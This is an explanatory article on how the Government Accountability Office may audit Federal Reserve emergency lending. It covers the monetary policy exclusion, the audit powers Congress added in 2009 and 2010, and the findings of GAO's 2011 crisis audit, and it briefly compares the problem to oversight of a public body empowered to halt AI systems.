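# Government Accountability Office audits of Federal Reserve emergency programs and the Audit the Fed campaign

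## The Federal Reserve's emergency lending and the bodies that audit it

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. In a financial panic it can lend enormous sums within days to firms that have lost their other lenders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, later examines parts of that lending. It can recommend changes but not order them. A provision of the US Code, the monetary policy exclusion, bars GAO from auditing the Fed's decisions on interest rates and money, its foreign transactions, and the deliberations behind them. Supporters of the "Audit the Fed" political campaign want Congress to repeal that provision and allow what they call a full audit.

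Some public bodies have to act fast and without political direction, often on information they cannot publish at the time. Somebody still has to audit them afterwards, and it is hard to do that without gradually taking over their decisions. The dispute over auditing the Fed is one case of this problem, which the Fed has faced for decades. Any government that wants the power to halt a dangerous AI system in an emergency will face it too.

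### Who decides what at the Fed

The Board of Governors, a federal agency in Washington, is at the center of the system. The President nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve single 14-year terms, and by statute a President can remove them only for cause. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), which reports its audit of the crisis lending, notes that neither the President nor Congress has to approve the governors' decisions.

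The twelve regional Reserve Banks are federally chartered corporations, not federal agencies. Each has nine directors. The commercial banks that hold its stock elect six, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. Reserve Banks lend to commercial banks, examine them, process payments, and buy and sell securities on the system's behalf.

The Board generally makes policy and the Reserve Banks carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that monetary policy is the exception. The Federal Open Market Committee sets it, and its members are all seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four other Reserve Bank presidents in rotation. Emergency loans require a decision by the Board, not the Committee, although the seven governors make up a majority of the Committee.

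The Fed covers its costs with interest on the securities it owns and sends most of what is left to the Treasury, so a loss on its lending reaches taxpayers indirectly, as a smaller payment. Congress does not vote on the Fed's budget and cannot use the yearly spending bills to pressure it, as it can with other agencies. That is probably part of the reason audits matter so much in arguments about the Fed.

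### Where monetary policy and crisis lending overlap

The Board defines monetary policy as what a central bank does to influence the availability and cost of money and credit to pursue national economic goals. For the Fed, those goals are maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Its main instrument is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Other interest rates move with it.

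A sound bank can run out of cash when its own lenders panic and stop lending to it. As lender of last resort, the central bank then lends to it against collateral until those lenders return. The Federal Reserve ordinarily does this through the discount window, which serves banks. Emergency lending, in the strict sense, means lending under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which can reach other kinds of borrowers. A program that the Fed sets up under that section for a whole class of borrowers is called a credit facility.

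The Term Auction Facility, which the Board announced in December 2007, shows why the two activities are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Banks were struggling to borrow for terms of a month or more, but they avoided the discount window because they feared that creditors would hear of it and take it as a sign of distress. In August the Board had already cut the discount rate by half a percentage point and extended the loans from overnight to as much as 30 days, with little effect at first. So the Fed began auctioning loans. Banks bid together, the auction set the interest rate, and the money arrived three days later, all of which made a bid look less like a sign of distress. Loans outstanding peaked at $493 billion.

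When a Reserve Bank lends, it adds reserves to the banking system, and in 2007 extra reserves pushed the federal funds rate down. GAO explains that a $75 billion auction could therefore push the rate below the Committee's target unless the New York Reserve Bank sold $75 billion of Treasury securities to drain the same amount of reserves. One advantage of auctions over the discount window was that the Fed chose the amount in advance and could plan the offsetting sale. An auditor who asked why an auction was $75 billion rather than $150 billion would soon be asking about interest-rate policy.

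The Board created the facility under its ordinary powers by revising its discount window rules, so legally it was not emergency lending. Congress still included it in the 2011 audit, along with the Fed's purchases of $1.25 trillion of mortgage-backed securities. The Committee had authorized those purchases as open market operations, its standard tool of monetary policy, but they were meant both to lower long-term interest rates and to support a damaged mortgage market. Bond purchases are still hard to classify, but the reserve problem has eased because banks now hold so many reserves that the Fed steers the federal funds rate mainly through the interest it pays on them.

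### Section 13(3) and its revival in 2008

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a March 2020 briefing on emergency lending, counts 123 loans to nonfinancial firms between 1932 and 1936, totaling $1.5 million. The Fed then made no loans to nonbanks under the section until 2008.

Emergency lending was subject to few conditions in 2008. At least five governors had to find "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase with no specific legal definition. The Reserve Bank had to be satisfied with the security for the loan and obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banking institutions. An auditor can check from the file how many governors voted for the loan and whether the evidence exists, but whether the circumstances were exigent or the security was good enough is a matter of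 judgment.

The Fed revived the section because the panic had spread to firms that could not use the discount window. Large securities dealers financed themselves through repurchase agreements, short loans in which the borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back at a set price. The lender pays less than the securities are worth, and the difference, called the "haircut", protects the lender if their value falls. If the haircut on $100 of bonds goes from $5 to $20, the dealer must find another $15 at once or sell bonds into a falling market. In early March 2008, lenders were raising haircuts on many securities and becoming less willing to accept mortgage-related ones.

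The Board invoked section 13(3) four times that month. It first authorized a facility that lent Treasury securities to dealers in exchange for collateral that was harder to finance. Part of that facility fell within the Fed's ordinary powers, but the Board needed section 13(3) for the auctions that accepted private mortgage-backed securities. Within days it also approved an overnight loan to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns from failing, a commitment to lend up to $30 billion against Bear Stearns's assets, and a facility for overnight cash loans to dealers. The Board authorized more programs after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, and at the peak the crisis programs together had more than $1 trillion outstanding. GAO notes that officials often settled a program's authorization and first terms over days or weeks.

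In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power. The Fed may now lend under section 13(3) only through facilities with broad eligibility, not to a single firm or an insolvent one, and only with the Treasury Secretary's prior approval. A 2015 Fed rule requires at least five eligible borrowers. The Fed has continued to use the power, opening six facilities in March 2020 as the coronavirus pandemic hit markets and another emergency program after bank failures in 2023.

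### Three kinds of audit

Much of the public argument conflates different things called audits. Government auditors in the United States follow common standards, set out in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). The definitions from those standards appear in GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards).

In a financial statement audit, an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether an organization's accounts are fair in all material respects under a stated set of accounting rules. An internal control review examines the procedures that keep records accurate, assets safe and staff within their authority, such as a rule that the person who approves a loan may not also pay it out. A performance audit examines how well a program works, so that managers and overseers can improve it and the public can hold someone to account.

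If a Reserve Bank lends $10 billion to a securities dealer with mortgage bonds as collateral, the accountant auditing the financial statements checks whether the loan is recorded at the right value. A reviewer of internal controls looks for proof that someone independent priced the bonds and that the loan stayed within the limits the Board set. A performance auditor might ask whether the haircut on the bonds protected taxpayers, or whether other dealers in the same position got the same terms.

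GAO's examples of suitable objectives for a performance audit range from whether an agency follows sound purchasing practices to whether a different approach would have produced better results. The second question requires the auditor to compare the agency's decision with its alternatives, which the first does not. The dispute over a full audit of the Federal Reserve is mostly about how far GAO should be allowed to go toward making such comparisons.

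### Who audits the Fed now

Several bodies share the work, and they do different parts of it.

| Auditor | Whose work it examines | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside accounting firm | The Board, the Reserve Banks and companies set up to run facilities | Financial statement audits and audits of controls over financial reporting |
| Internal auditors of each Reserve Bank | Their own bank | Reviews of internal controls, compliance and operations |
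| Board staff who oversee the Reserve Banks | The Reserve Banks | Yearly examinations, including controls |
| Inspector general | The Board, and tasks it delegates to the Reserve Banks | Audits and evaluations of programs and controls; criminal investigations |
| GAO | The Board and the Reserve Banks, outside the monetary policy exclusion | Mainly performance audits |

The accounting firm KPMG audited the Reserve Banks' 2025 financial statements for fees of $9.3 million, according to the New York Fed's *External Auditor Independence*. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) announced in March that the opinions on the whole system were clean. Deloitte had also given the Reserve Banks clean opinions for every year from 2007 to 2010, when the emergency loans were on their books.

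A clean audit opinion gives reasonable assurance that the figures are free of material error, but it does not assess whether a loan was wise. No standard-setting body has written accounting rules for a central bank, so the Board writes the Reserve Banks' rules itself, and "presented fairly" means fairly by those rules. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve System Audited Annual Financial Statements* explains that the banks carry their policy securities at amortized cost (roughly, the purchase price, adjusted gradually toward the value at maturity) and not at market value. The Board reasons that the Fed does not buy bonds for profit and that a fall in their price does not stop it from meeting its obligations. That seems defensible, and the notes to the accounts disclose the difference.

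The New York Reserve Bank's internal auditors examined ten of the crisis programs and special-purpose companies between 2008 and 2010. The auditors report to a committee of the bank's directors, not to its managers. Board staff also reviewed most of the programs, partly to check whether the New York bank was doing what the Board had authorized.

The inspector general, who works within the Board but is legally independent of it, reviewed six of the section 13(3) facilities in 2010. The office issued 22 reports in 2024, nine of them on the Board's programs and operations, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve System Audits*. In 2026 the inspector general found that the Board's information security program was no longer effective, according to American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*.

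GAO is separate from the Fed and answers to Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. In 2024 it completed 12 projects involving the Fed, on subjects such as bank supervision and losses on pandemic loans to mid-sized businesses, but none on interest-rate policy. Its weakness is that the Fed can choose not to act on its advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) lists five recommendations marked as priorities for the Board in May 2025, none of which the Board had carried out by June 2026.

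The Fed is audited, contrary to common belief. As Charles Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, said in a 2015 television interview reproduced in Wrightson's *Congressional Oversight*, the Fed already has financial audits, and the dispute is about "policy audits". The St. Louis Fed's *Is the Fed Audited?* concedes that monetary policy is not audited in the traditional sense, and says this is because there are no clear-cut standards for auditing a policy decision. It then points to what the Fed publishes, such as minutes three weeks after each meeting and transcripts about five years later. These disclosures let outsiders judge a decision, but the Congressional Research Service is right to treat disclosure and oversight as separate issues, because oversight requires someone independent to evaluate the decision.

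### Process, merits and the AI overseer

A process review is an audit of authority, records, controls, conflicts of interest and equal treatment. In a merits review, the auditor judges whether the decision itself was right. The danger in a merits review is second-guessing, where reviewers substitute their own judgment for the decision-maker's, often using facts that came to light later.

The rescue of Bear Stearns and the failure of Lehman Brothers six months later raise questions about both process and merits. A process review would cover whether five governors voted for the Bear Stearns loan and who valued the collateral. Whether the Fed should have saved one firm and not the other is a hard question about the merits. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman at the time, later testified that Lehman lacked adequate collateral, but the collateral was also in doubt in some rescues that went ahead.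 The Congressional Research Service describes officials judging whether firms were solvent in a "fog of war", with asset prices falling and no way to know whether they would recover, whereas a reviewer years later knows what happened to prices.

An AI overseer is a public body, existing or proposed, with power to restrict or stop the development or use of an AI system. Its nearest equivalent to an emergency loan is an emergency order, which restricts or stops a system at once, before the usual procedure is complete. Like the governors in March 2008, its officials would have to act on partial and confidential evidence, with a great deal of other people's money at stake. Everyone would see the harm if they wrongly waited, but if they halted a dangerous system in time, the company could say afterwards that there had never been any danger. An auditor who arrived a year later could easily check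 their authority and records, but would find it far harder to judge whether they had been right.

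## What the law lets the GAO examine

Section 714 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* sets out what GAO may examine at the Fed. It says the Comptroller General "shall audit" the Board and the Reserve Banks, so GAO may look at anything the Fed does unless another provision prevents it. The monetary policy exclusion, in the second sentence of subsection (b), dates from 1978 and puts a good deal off limits. Subsections (e), added in 2009, and (f), added in 2010, allow GAO to examine excluded matters in particular cases. The exclusion still stands, and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2017* (2017) explains that bills for a full audit would delete it.

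### The four exclusions of 1978

GAO hardly audited the Fed before 1978. In *H.R. 2176, a Bill to Amend the Accounting and Auditing Act*, Morse (1977) told Congress on GAO's behalf that GAO had checked the Board's expense vouchers until 1933, when Congress declared that the Board's funds were not government money. After that, GAO could examine little more than the work Reserve Banks did for the Treasury and, from 1966, the destruction of worn-out banknotes.

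The Federal Banking Agency Audit Act of 1978 opened the rest of the Fed to GAO, with four exceptions. Under subsection (b), audits of the Board and the Reserve Banks may not include:

- **(b)(1)** transactions for or with a foreign central bank, a foreign government or a nonprivate international financing organization;
- **(b)(2)** deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy, which Congress defined to include discount window lending, bank reserves, credit for buying securities, interest on deposits and open market operations;
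- **(b)(3)** transactions that the Federal Open Market Committee directs;
- **(b)(4)** discussions and communications within the Fed about any of these matters.

These exclusions depend on the subject of an audit, whatever the auditor wants to find out about it. They bar the GAO from checking whether the New York Reserve Bank recorded a bond purchase correctly, as well as from judging whether the purchase was a mistake.

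Congress chose a wider exclusion than GAO had proposed. The 1977 bill already excluded open market transactions, and Morse objected that the Reserve Banks held more than $100 billion of the securities involved, about 80 percent of their combined assets. He did not see how GAO could satisfactorily audit the system without examining those transactions. He suggested that if Congress was worried about the Fed's independence, it could let GAO examine them but forbid it to draw conclusions or make recommendations about their economic effects.

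In October 1993, Comptroller General Charles Bowsher testified about the effects of that choice. About 90 percent of the Reserve Banks' $368 billion in assets came from operations that GAO could not audit. The House Banking Committee had asked about the New York Reserve Bank's securities auctions, the Fed's interventions in currency markets, and its safeguards against leaks of inside information about both. Bowsher answered that the restrictions would seriously limit any study that needed data on actual transactions. The exclusion seems to have protected more than monetary policy, since an auditor can investigate a leak without judging interest rate decisions.

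GAO still examined many of the Fed's activities. By 1993 it had studied bank supervision, the prices the Fed charged for payment services and the security of its wire transfers. The Fed's general counsel, Alvarez (2009), reported in *Federal Reserve Transparency* that GAO had completed 14 projects involving the Fed in less than nine months of 2009.

### Whether emergency lending counts as monetary policy

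The 1978 act does not mention emergency lending, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the act's exclusions were read as covering it. This became important when the Fed began lending on a huge scale in 2008.

Alvarez defended that reading for facilities open to a whole class of borrowers. With the federal funds rate near zero, the Fed could not cut it much further, so it used broad facilities to unfreeze credit markets and narrow the gaps between interest rates. He argued that these facilities were tools of monetary policy and that the exclusion should cover them. He accepted that loans to particular firms were fundamentally different.

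The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) argues that the Fed's monetary policy authority does not come from section 13(3). It adds that monetary policy, unlike lending to private firms, involves no credit risk, because the Fed conducts it by buying only government or government-guaranteed securities.

Alvarez is right that a broad lending facility can have some of the same effects as an interest-rate cut. But almost anything a central bank does in a panic affects the price of credit, so his test would prevent the GAO from examining nearly all crisis lending. Congress has since resolved part of the disagreement through legislation, without deciding which side had the better definition.

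### Help for a single firm

In May 2009, Congress added subsection (e) through the Helping Families Save Their Homes Act. Despite the exclusion, GAO may now audit any action the Board takes under section 13(3) "with respect to a single and specific partnership or corporation". According to Alvarez, this covered Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG, and the banks Citigroup and Bank of America. GAO still could not audit facilities for a whole class of borrowers.

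Subsection (e) does not list permitted purposes. On its face, it lets GAO examine both who valued Bear Stearns's assets and whether the Fed should have rescued the firm. Examining the second question would be a merits review, and Congress did not open emergency decisions to that much scrutiny anywhere else in section 714. The subsection covers only actions taken, so a decision to refuse a firm a rescue loan, as with Lehman Brothers, would not obviously qualify.

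The Dodd-Frank Act then banned emergency loans to single firms, which removed most future cases under subsection (e). Section 13(3), as the Federal Reserve publishes it, also rules out a program structured to take assets off one company's balance sheet or set up to help one company avoid bankruptcy. Subsection (e), GAO's widest authority over emergency lending, therefore applies mainly to the old rescues, a kind of loan the Fed may no longer make. It might also matter if the Board broke the ban or designed a facility for one firm while calling it broad, or if Congress restored the old power, but none of these seems likely to happen often.

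### The four purposes of subsection (f)

Subsection (f), which Congress added through the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, covers credit facilities under section 13(3). It also covers discount window loans and open market transactions, so long as they meet the definition in the section of the Federal Reserve Act on disclosure. The Congressional Research Service notes that GAO had never before been allowed to audit either. It may do so "solely" to assess:

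- **(f)(2)(A)** operational integrity, accounting, financial reporting and internal controls;
- **(f)(2)(B)** how effectively the policies on security and collateral reduce risk to the Reserve Bank and taxpayers;
- **(f)(2)(C)** whether the facility or transaction inappropriately favors some participants over other eligible institutions;
- **(f)(2)(D)** the policies for selecting, using and paying outside contractors.

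The GAO decides whether such an audit is appropriate and must report to Congress within 90 days of finishing one. It may recommend changes in law or practice on the matters it audited.

The law is now fairly close to what Morse suggested in 1977, since it lets the GAO examine the transactions, but only for certain purposes. People often summarize this as "process yes, merits no", which is roughly right except for collateral. To decide whether a collateral policy was effective, an auditor has to judge whether the haircuts were large enough, and that is a judgment about the merits of a decision.

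A larger haircut protects taxpayers but leaves the borrower with less cash in a panic. Under (f)(2)(B), GAO can criticize the Fed for taking too much risk, but no clause lets it criticize terms so strict that the facility failed to help. In principle, this could make officials more cautious when Congress wanted them to lend.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the 2010 act did not authorize GAO to evaluate the Fed's monetary actions as economic policy. Levin and Skinner (2023), in *Central Bank Undersight*, object that this leaves GAO unable to assess the efficiency and effectiveness of the Fed's bond-buying programs, including the purchases of 2020–22, which they expect to cost taxpayers more than $1 trillion. GAO could still check how the New York Reserve Bank carried out those trades and whether it treated dealers fairly.

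### Access to records and the delay on names

Within these limits, GAO has strong powers to get information. Subsection (d) lets it examine the Fed's records and property, make copies, and interview officers, employees and contractors. (Until 1996, most of GAO's working papers had to stay at the audited agency, which had to supply "suitable and lockable offices".) For audits under subsections (e) and (f), GAO can also request information from the companies the Fed sets up to run its programs and from borrowers, including their accountants and financial advisers, to the extent the request concerns the Fed's help. The Fed has to write this right of access into its agreements with recipients. For example, if a securities dealer pledged doubtful bonds, GAO could ask the dealer for its records on them.

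In 1993 Bowsher suggested that any wider authority for GAO should come with delays in its access to some confidential information, so that it could not review policy decisions as the Fed made them. The law Congress passed in 2010 instead gives GAO access when it asks and delays publication. Subsection (f) does not require GAO to wait until a facility has stopped lending.

In an audit under subsection (f), GAO may not tell anyone, including Congress, until the publication delay ends who borrowed, how much they borrowed, or what identifiable collateral they pledged. The Fed defends this secrecy by pointing to the stigma that kept banks away from the discount window in 2007. Only the Maiden Lane companies, created to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG, are exempt.

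GAO no longer has to withhold the details once the Fed publishes them. Otherwise, GAO must release an unredacted report one year after the Board ends the facility's authorization. If the Board never formally ends it, the law treats the facility as terminated 24 months after its last loan, so GAO waits at most three years from that loan. The Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks against government securities after the bank failures of 2023, stopped lending on March 11, 2024 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Unless the Board terminated the program or disclosed the names earlier, GAO could have to withhold them until March 2027. For discount window loans and open market transactions, GAO must wait for the Fed to release the details, which it does after about two years.

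Under a separate rule for audits of help to a single firm, GAO must keep the Fed's confidential information from the public, but subsection (c) does not stop it from sharing that information with the congressional committees responsible for the Fed.

Section 13(3) requires the Board to report to two congressional committees within seven days of authorizing emergency help and to identify the recipients. Yet GAO is not allowed to give the same committees the names it finds in a facility audit. If GAO concluded that a facility had favored one bank, it could report the favoritism but might have to leave out the bank's name. That makes the audit less useful to a legislator who wants to act quickly, although the eventual release of the names should still deter some abuse.

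### The one-time audit under section 1109

In section 1109 of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, Congress ordered GAO to conduct a one-time audit of the loans and other assistance the Fed had provided from December 1, 2007 until the act became law on July 21, 2010. GAO had to begin within 30 days and finish within a year. Congress exempted this audit from all the limits in section 714(b).

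Four of the five things the order listed to assess match the purposes in subsection (f) almost word for word. The fifth, in section 1109(a)(2)(E), is whether there were conflicts of interest in how the Fed established or operated each facility. Congress ordered a separate audit of how the Reserve Banks are governed, partly to find out whether conflicts of interest arise when commercial banks elect directors of the institutions that supervise them.

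Section 1109 also covered transactions that GAO normally could not audit. These included foreign currency swap lines, under which the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency and later reverses the trade. Swap lines ordinarily fall under the exclusion for foreign transactions in (b)(1). The section also covered the Fed's purchases of mortgage-backed securities, which (b)(2) and (b)(3) excluded as open market operations. For both, GAO could now examine controls, risk, favoritism, contractors and conflicts of interest, but the mandate did not cover whether the policy had been a good idea.

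Only part of that access was permanent. Subsection (f) does not mention swap lines, so the exclusion appears to have applied to them again once the one-time audit ended. Subsection (f) can cover later mortgage bond purchases if they meet its definition of an open market transaction.

Section 1109 also required the Board to publish, by December 1, 2010, the name of every recipient, including foreign central banks, with the amounts, the terms and the rationale for each program. GAO's report was not due until the following July, so the secrecy rules mattered much less for this audit than they would for a new one.

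There is no obvious monetary policy reason for leaving conflicts of interest out of the permanent list, since an auditor can find out whether an official owned shares in a borrower without taking a position on interest rates. GAO can probably reach part of the subject through internal controls, for example by checking whether a Reserve Bank has rules on staff investments and enforces them. It is less clear that GAO can examine whether a particular official's interests influenced the design of a facility. Congress wrote both lists in the same act and put conflicts in only one, so the Fed's lawyers could credibly argue that the omission was deliberate.

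### Eight questions about one facility

The Main Street Lending Program of 2020 is a good test because enough time has passed to see how its loans turned out. Banks lent to small and midsize businesses and nonprofits, and the Fed bought 95 percent of each loan through several related facilities. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026), borrowers had fully repaid 70 percent of the 1,830 loans by January 5, 2026. Another 16 percent had ended in losses, and nearly 14 percent were still outstanding after they should have closed.

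The table treats the program as one facility and sorts eight possible audit questions under section 714.

| Question | Status | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Boston Reserve Bank, which manages the loans, record losses correctly and follow its controls? | Permitted | (f)(2)(A) |
| Did the rules on security do enough to protect taxpayers? | Permitted | (f)(2)(B) |
| Did the program improperly favor some eligible participants over others? | Permitted | (f)(2)(C) |
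| Should the Fed have kept interest rates lower while the loans were outstanding? | Barred | (b)(2) |
| What did Committee members tell each other about the program's implications for interest rates? | Barred | (b)(4) |
| Were circumstances "unusual and exigent" enough to justify the program? | Disputed | Not listed in (f)(2); barred by (b)(2) if the program is monetary policy |
| Did the program improve the flow of credit enough to be worth its losses? | Disputed | Not listed in (f)(2); barred by (b)(2) if the program is monetary policy |
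| Did anyone who designed the program stand to gain from it? | Disputed | Not listed in (f)(2), but listed in section 1109(a)(2)(E); partly within (f)(2)(A) |

The question about interest rates is realistic, because GAO built statistical models of the loans and found that higher interest rates were generally associated with a lower likelihood of full repayment. GAO can publish that finding, but it cannot say that the Fed should have set rates differently.

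The disputed questions depend largely on the word "solely". If a credit facility is monetary policy, as Alvarez argued in 2009, then GAO may examine it only for the four listed purposes. If it is not, a lawyer could argue that GAO's general duty to audit the Fed already covers the facility, and that "solely" limits only the extra permission in subsection (f). The narrower reading seems better, because Congress would have had little reason to list four purposes if GAO could already audit the facilities for any purpose. The Congressional Research Service also reads the law narrowly.

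GAO has gone beyond the four purposes when Congress gave it another mandate. Section 4026(f) of the CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law, requires yearly GAO reports on the lending the act funded, including Main Street. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020) judged that the programs had likely improved some corporate and municipal credit markets. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2021) reported that economic indicators suggested they had helped improve liquidity and access to credit. Both reports assessed whether the programs worked, so GAO can address at least the credit part of the question about credit and losses for Main Street, though its authority to do so comes from a different statute.

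In 2009, Congress had also clarified that GAO could audit the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, a joint venture of the Fed and the Treasury, as part of its reviews of the Treasury's bank bailout fund. Alvarez argued that this let GAO assess only how the Treasury's fund performed, not the Fed's decision to take part.

GAO has tended to report the reasons officials gave for why an emergency justified a program. Its 2011 audit reviewed the "basis and purpose" of each authorization.

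## The 2011 audit of the crisis programs

GAO started the one-time audit in August 2010 and published it on July 21, 2011. The auditors found that none of the closed programs had lost money, and they saw no sign that the Fed had systematically favored particular borrowers. But they also found that the Reserve Banks had awarded most of their largest contracts without competition, and that the Fed could not produce documents explaining some of its decisions about who could borrow.

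### Programs, evidence and gaps

These were the main loans and lending programs in the period the audit covered, from December 2007 to July 2010. They peaked at different times, so adding up the last column would overstate the total.

| Program | What it did | Peak outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines | Supplied dollars to 14 foreign central banks | $586 billion |
| Term Auction Facility | Auctioned loans to banks | $493 billion |
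| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Financed purchases of companies' short-term debt | $348 billion |
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Lent Treasury securities to dealers | $236 billion |
| Money market fund liquidity facility | Lent to banks that bought short-term debt from money market funds | $152 billion |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Lent cash overnight to dealers | $130 billion |
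| AIG credit line | Lent to the insurer AIG | $72 billion |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Lent to investors who bought securities backed by loans | $48 billion |
| Loans to affiliates of four dealers | Lent on terms like those of the Primary Dealer Credit Facility | $41 billion |
| Maiden Lane companies | Bought assets linked to Bear Stearns (one company) and AIG (two) | $29 billion, $24 billion and $20 billion |

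The audit also covered the $1.25 trillion of mortgage bond purchases and several commitments under which the Fed never lent anything, including those to Citigroup and Bank of America.

GAO relied heavily on the Fed's own files. Its staff read the documents supporting each authorization, the larger vendor contracts, decisions on conflict-of-interest waivers, and board minutes from the New York and Boston Reserve Banks. They interviewed officials at the Board and at the Reserve Banks of New York, which ran most of the programs; Boston, which ran one; and Richmond, which handled the commitment to Bank of America. For the accounts, they checked whether Deloitte's working papers supported its conclusions rather than repeating its audits. For collateral, they analyzed detailed data from the Term Auction Facility and the Primary Dealer Credit Facility.

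The audit had some important gaps. It left out ordinary discount window loans, the traditional form of lending to banks in a crisis, because Congress had not given GAO authority over those made before July 2010. It also left out a series of repurchase agreements that the New York Reserve Bank made with dealers in 2008 as open market operations. When GAO tested whether the Fed had treated borrowers equally, it looked only at the broad programs, not the rescues of individual firms. (A separate GAO report covers the AIG rescue.) The finding of no systematic favoritism therefore does not settle whether it was fair to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG but not Lehman Brothers, which is probably what most people had in mind when they asked about favoritism.

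### The $16 trillion figure

The audit's most widely quoted number is $16 trillion, which people often give as the amount the Fed lent in the crisis. It comes from a table of the largest borrowers, in which GAO added up every loan from six of the broad programs and got $16.115 trillion. But the emergency loans outstanding at any one time peaked at a little over $1 trillion, in late 2008.

Most of the difference comes from renewals. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility lent overnight, so a dealer that needed cash for several weeks took out a new loan every business day, and the total counts each one. GAO gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 billion overnight and renews the loan daily for 30 business days. The dealer never owes more than $10 billion, but its loans add $300 billion to the total. A one-month loan of $10 billion from the Term Auction Facility adds only $10 billion.

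In a second table, GAO adjusted for the length of the loans. The notes give the method, which is to multiply each loan by its term in days and divide by 365. A loan of $10 billion for a full year then counts as $10 billion, and a loan of $10 billion for one night counts as about $27 million. For 30 overnight loans in a row, the calculation is:

30 × $10 billion × 1/365 ≈ $0.82 billion

The result is the same for a single 30-day loan of $10 billion, because the borrower has the same amount of money for the same time.

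| Measure | $10 billion overnight, 30 nights in a row | $10 billion for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all loans | $300 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted for length | $0.82 billion | $0.82 billion |
| Most owed at any time | $10 billion | $10 billion |

(If the 30 loans fall on business days only, the adjusted figure is about $1.15 billion, because a loan made on a Friday runs until Monday.)

With this adjustment, the total falls from $16.115 trillion to $1.139 trillion. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which accounts for more than half of the unadjusted total, falls from $8.951 trillion to $35 billion. Bear Stearns, with $853 billion of loans in the first table, drops out of the top 20 borrowers. Bank of America moves from fourth place to first, with $67 billion, because it borrowed heavily from the Term Auction Facility for weeks at a time.

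The adjusted total measures borrowing over more than two and a half years, not the amount owed on any day, so its similarity to the peak of a little over $1 trillion is a coincidence. It also uses each loan's original term and ignores early repayment. This matters most for the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, whose loans ran for years and whose figure rises from $71 billion to $240 billion after the adjustment.

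The peak is the best of the three numbers for measuring how much money the Fed had at risk. The adjusted figures are better for comparing how much different firms relied on the Fed. The $16 trillion correctly totals the transactions but is badly misleading as a measure of money lent. It also leaves out the swap lines and most of the crisis help to individual firms, and about $2.3 trillion of it was loans of Treasury securities, not cash.

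### Contracts without competition

From 2008 through 2010, the Reserve Banks awarded 103 contracts, worth $659.4 million, to outside firms to help set up and run the programs. The Reserve Banks relied on these vendors most for the rescues of single firms, which accounted for more than three-quarters of both the contracts and the fees. Reserve Bank staff did not have the expertise to value the collateral AIG and Bear Stearns had put up. The investment manager BlackRock earned $181.8 million for managing the assets of the three Maiden Lane companies.

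The New York Reserve Bank awarded almost all the contracts. It awarded nearly two-thirds of them without competition, including 8 of the 10 largest, and these accounted for 79 percent of the fees. The largest, for $108.4 million, went to the investment bank Morgan Stanley for work on the AIG loan, including evaluating ways to sell off parts of the insurer.

The New York bank often had to hire contractors quickly. It picked the investment manager PIMCO to run the Commercial Paper Funding Facility one day after announcing the program, and PIMCO started work three weeks before it had a final contract. GAO concluded that the awards followed the bank's purchasing policy, which allowed exceptions in exigent circumstances.

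But the policy did not say when an exception had to end. Federal agencies, unlike Reserve Banks, must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which generally limits an urgent contract to the length of the emergency and to no more than a year. It also requires agencies to seek as many offers as practicable. The New York bank's longest and most expensive contracts lasted more than two years, and some could have run for ten. The bank contacted only one firm before awarding some of the largest contracts.

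Bank officials told the auditors that reopening some of these contracts to competition would have brought limited benefits. That may be true of a few, but the bank chose managers for its mortgage bond purchases through a competition that took as little as four weeks. It could probably have let the urgent contracts run for a few months and then asked for bids. The public paid less than the total fees because AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America had to reimburse $257.2 million, and income from the programs covered much of the rest.

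### Conflicts of interest among staff, vendors and directors

The New York Reserve Bank's code of conduct restricted employees' investments in banks and their affiliates, the firms the Reserve Bank normally dealt with. The code did not specifically prohibit owning shares in some other companies that received emergency help, such as AIG. For those companies, the Reserve Bank relied on a federal criminal law that generally bars employees from working on a matter in which they have a financial interest, unless they receive a waiver.

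GAO describes one waiver in detail. On September 19, 2008, three days after the Board authorized the AIG rescue, the New York bank's president allowed a senior official to keep investments in AIG and General Electric while advising on help for both companies. The bank's chief ethics officer had recommended the waiver because the official's work was critical, the two investments made up less than 5 percent of the official's financial holdings, and the AIG stake was very small. The ethics officer also worried that the official, who had inside information, might break securities law by selling.

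These reasons seem fairly strong for a decision made during a panic. Few good options remain once a crisis has begun, because the official may be unable to sell the shares lawfully or to step aside without harming the response. GAO argued that the existing rules left the Reserve Banks exposed to the appearance of a conflict, but it did not judge whether the waivers were appropriate. It also did not examine records of employees who stepped aside, because no law requires the bank to keep such records.

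Board staff replied that nobody could predict which nonbank firms would need help in a future crisis. That is a good objection to lengthening the list of shares officials may not own, but a weaker objection to deciding in advance who will check their holdings and how quickly.

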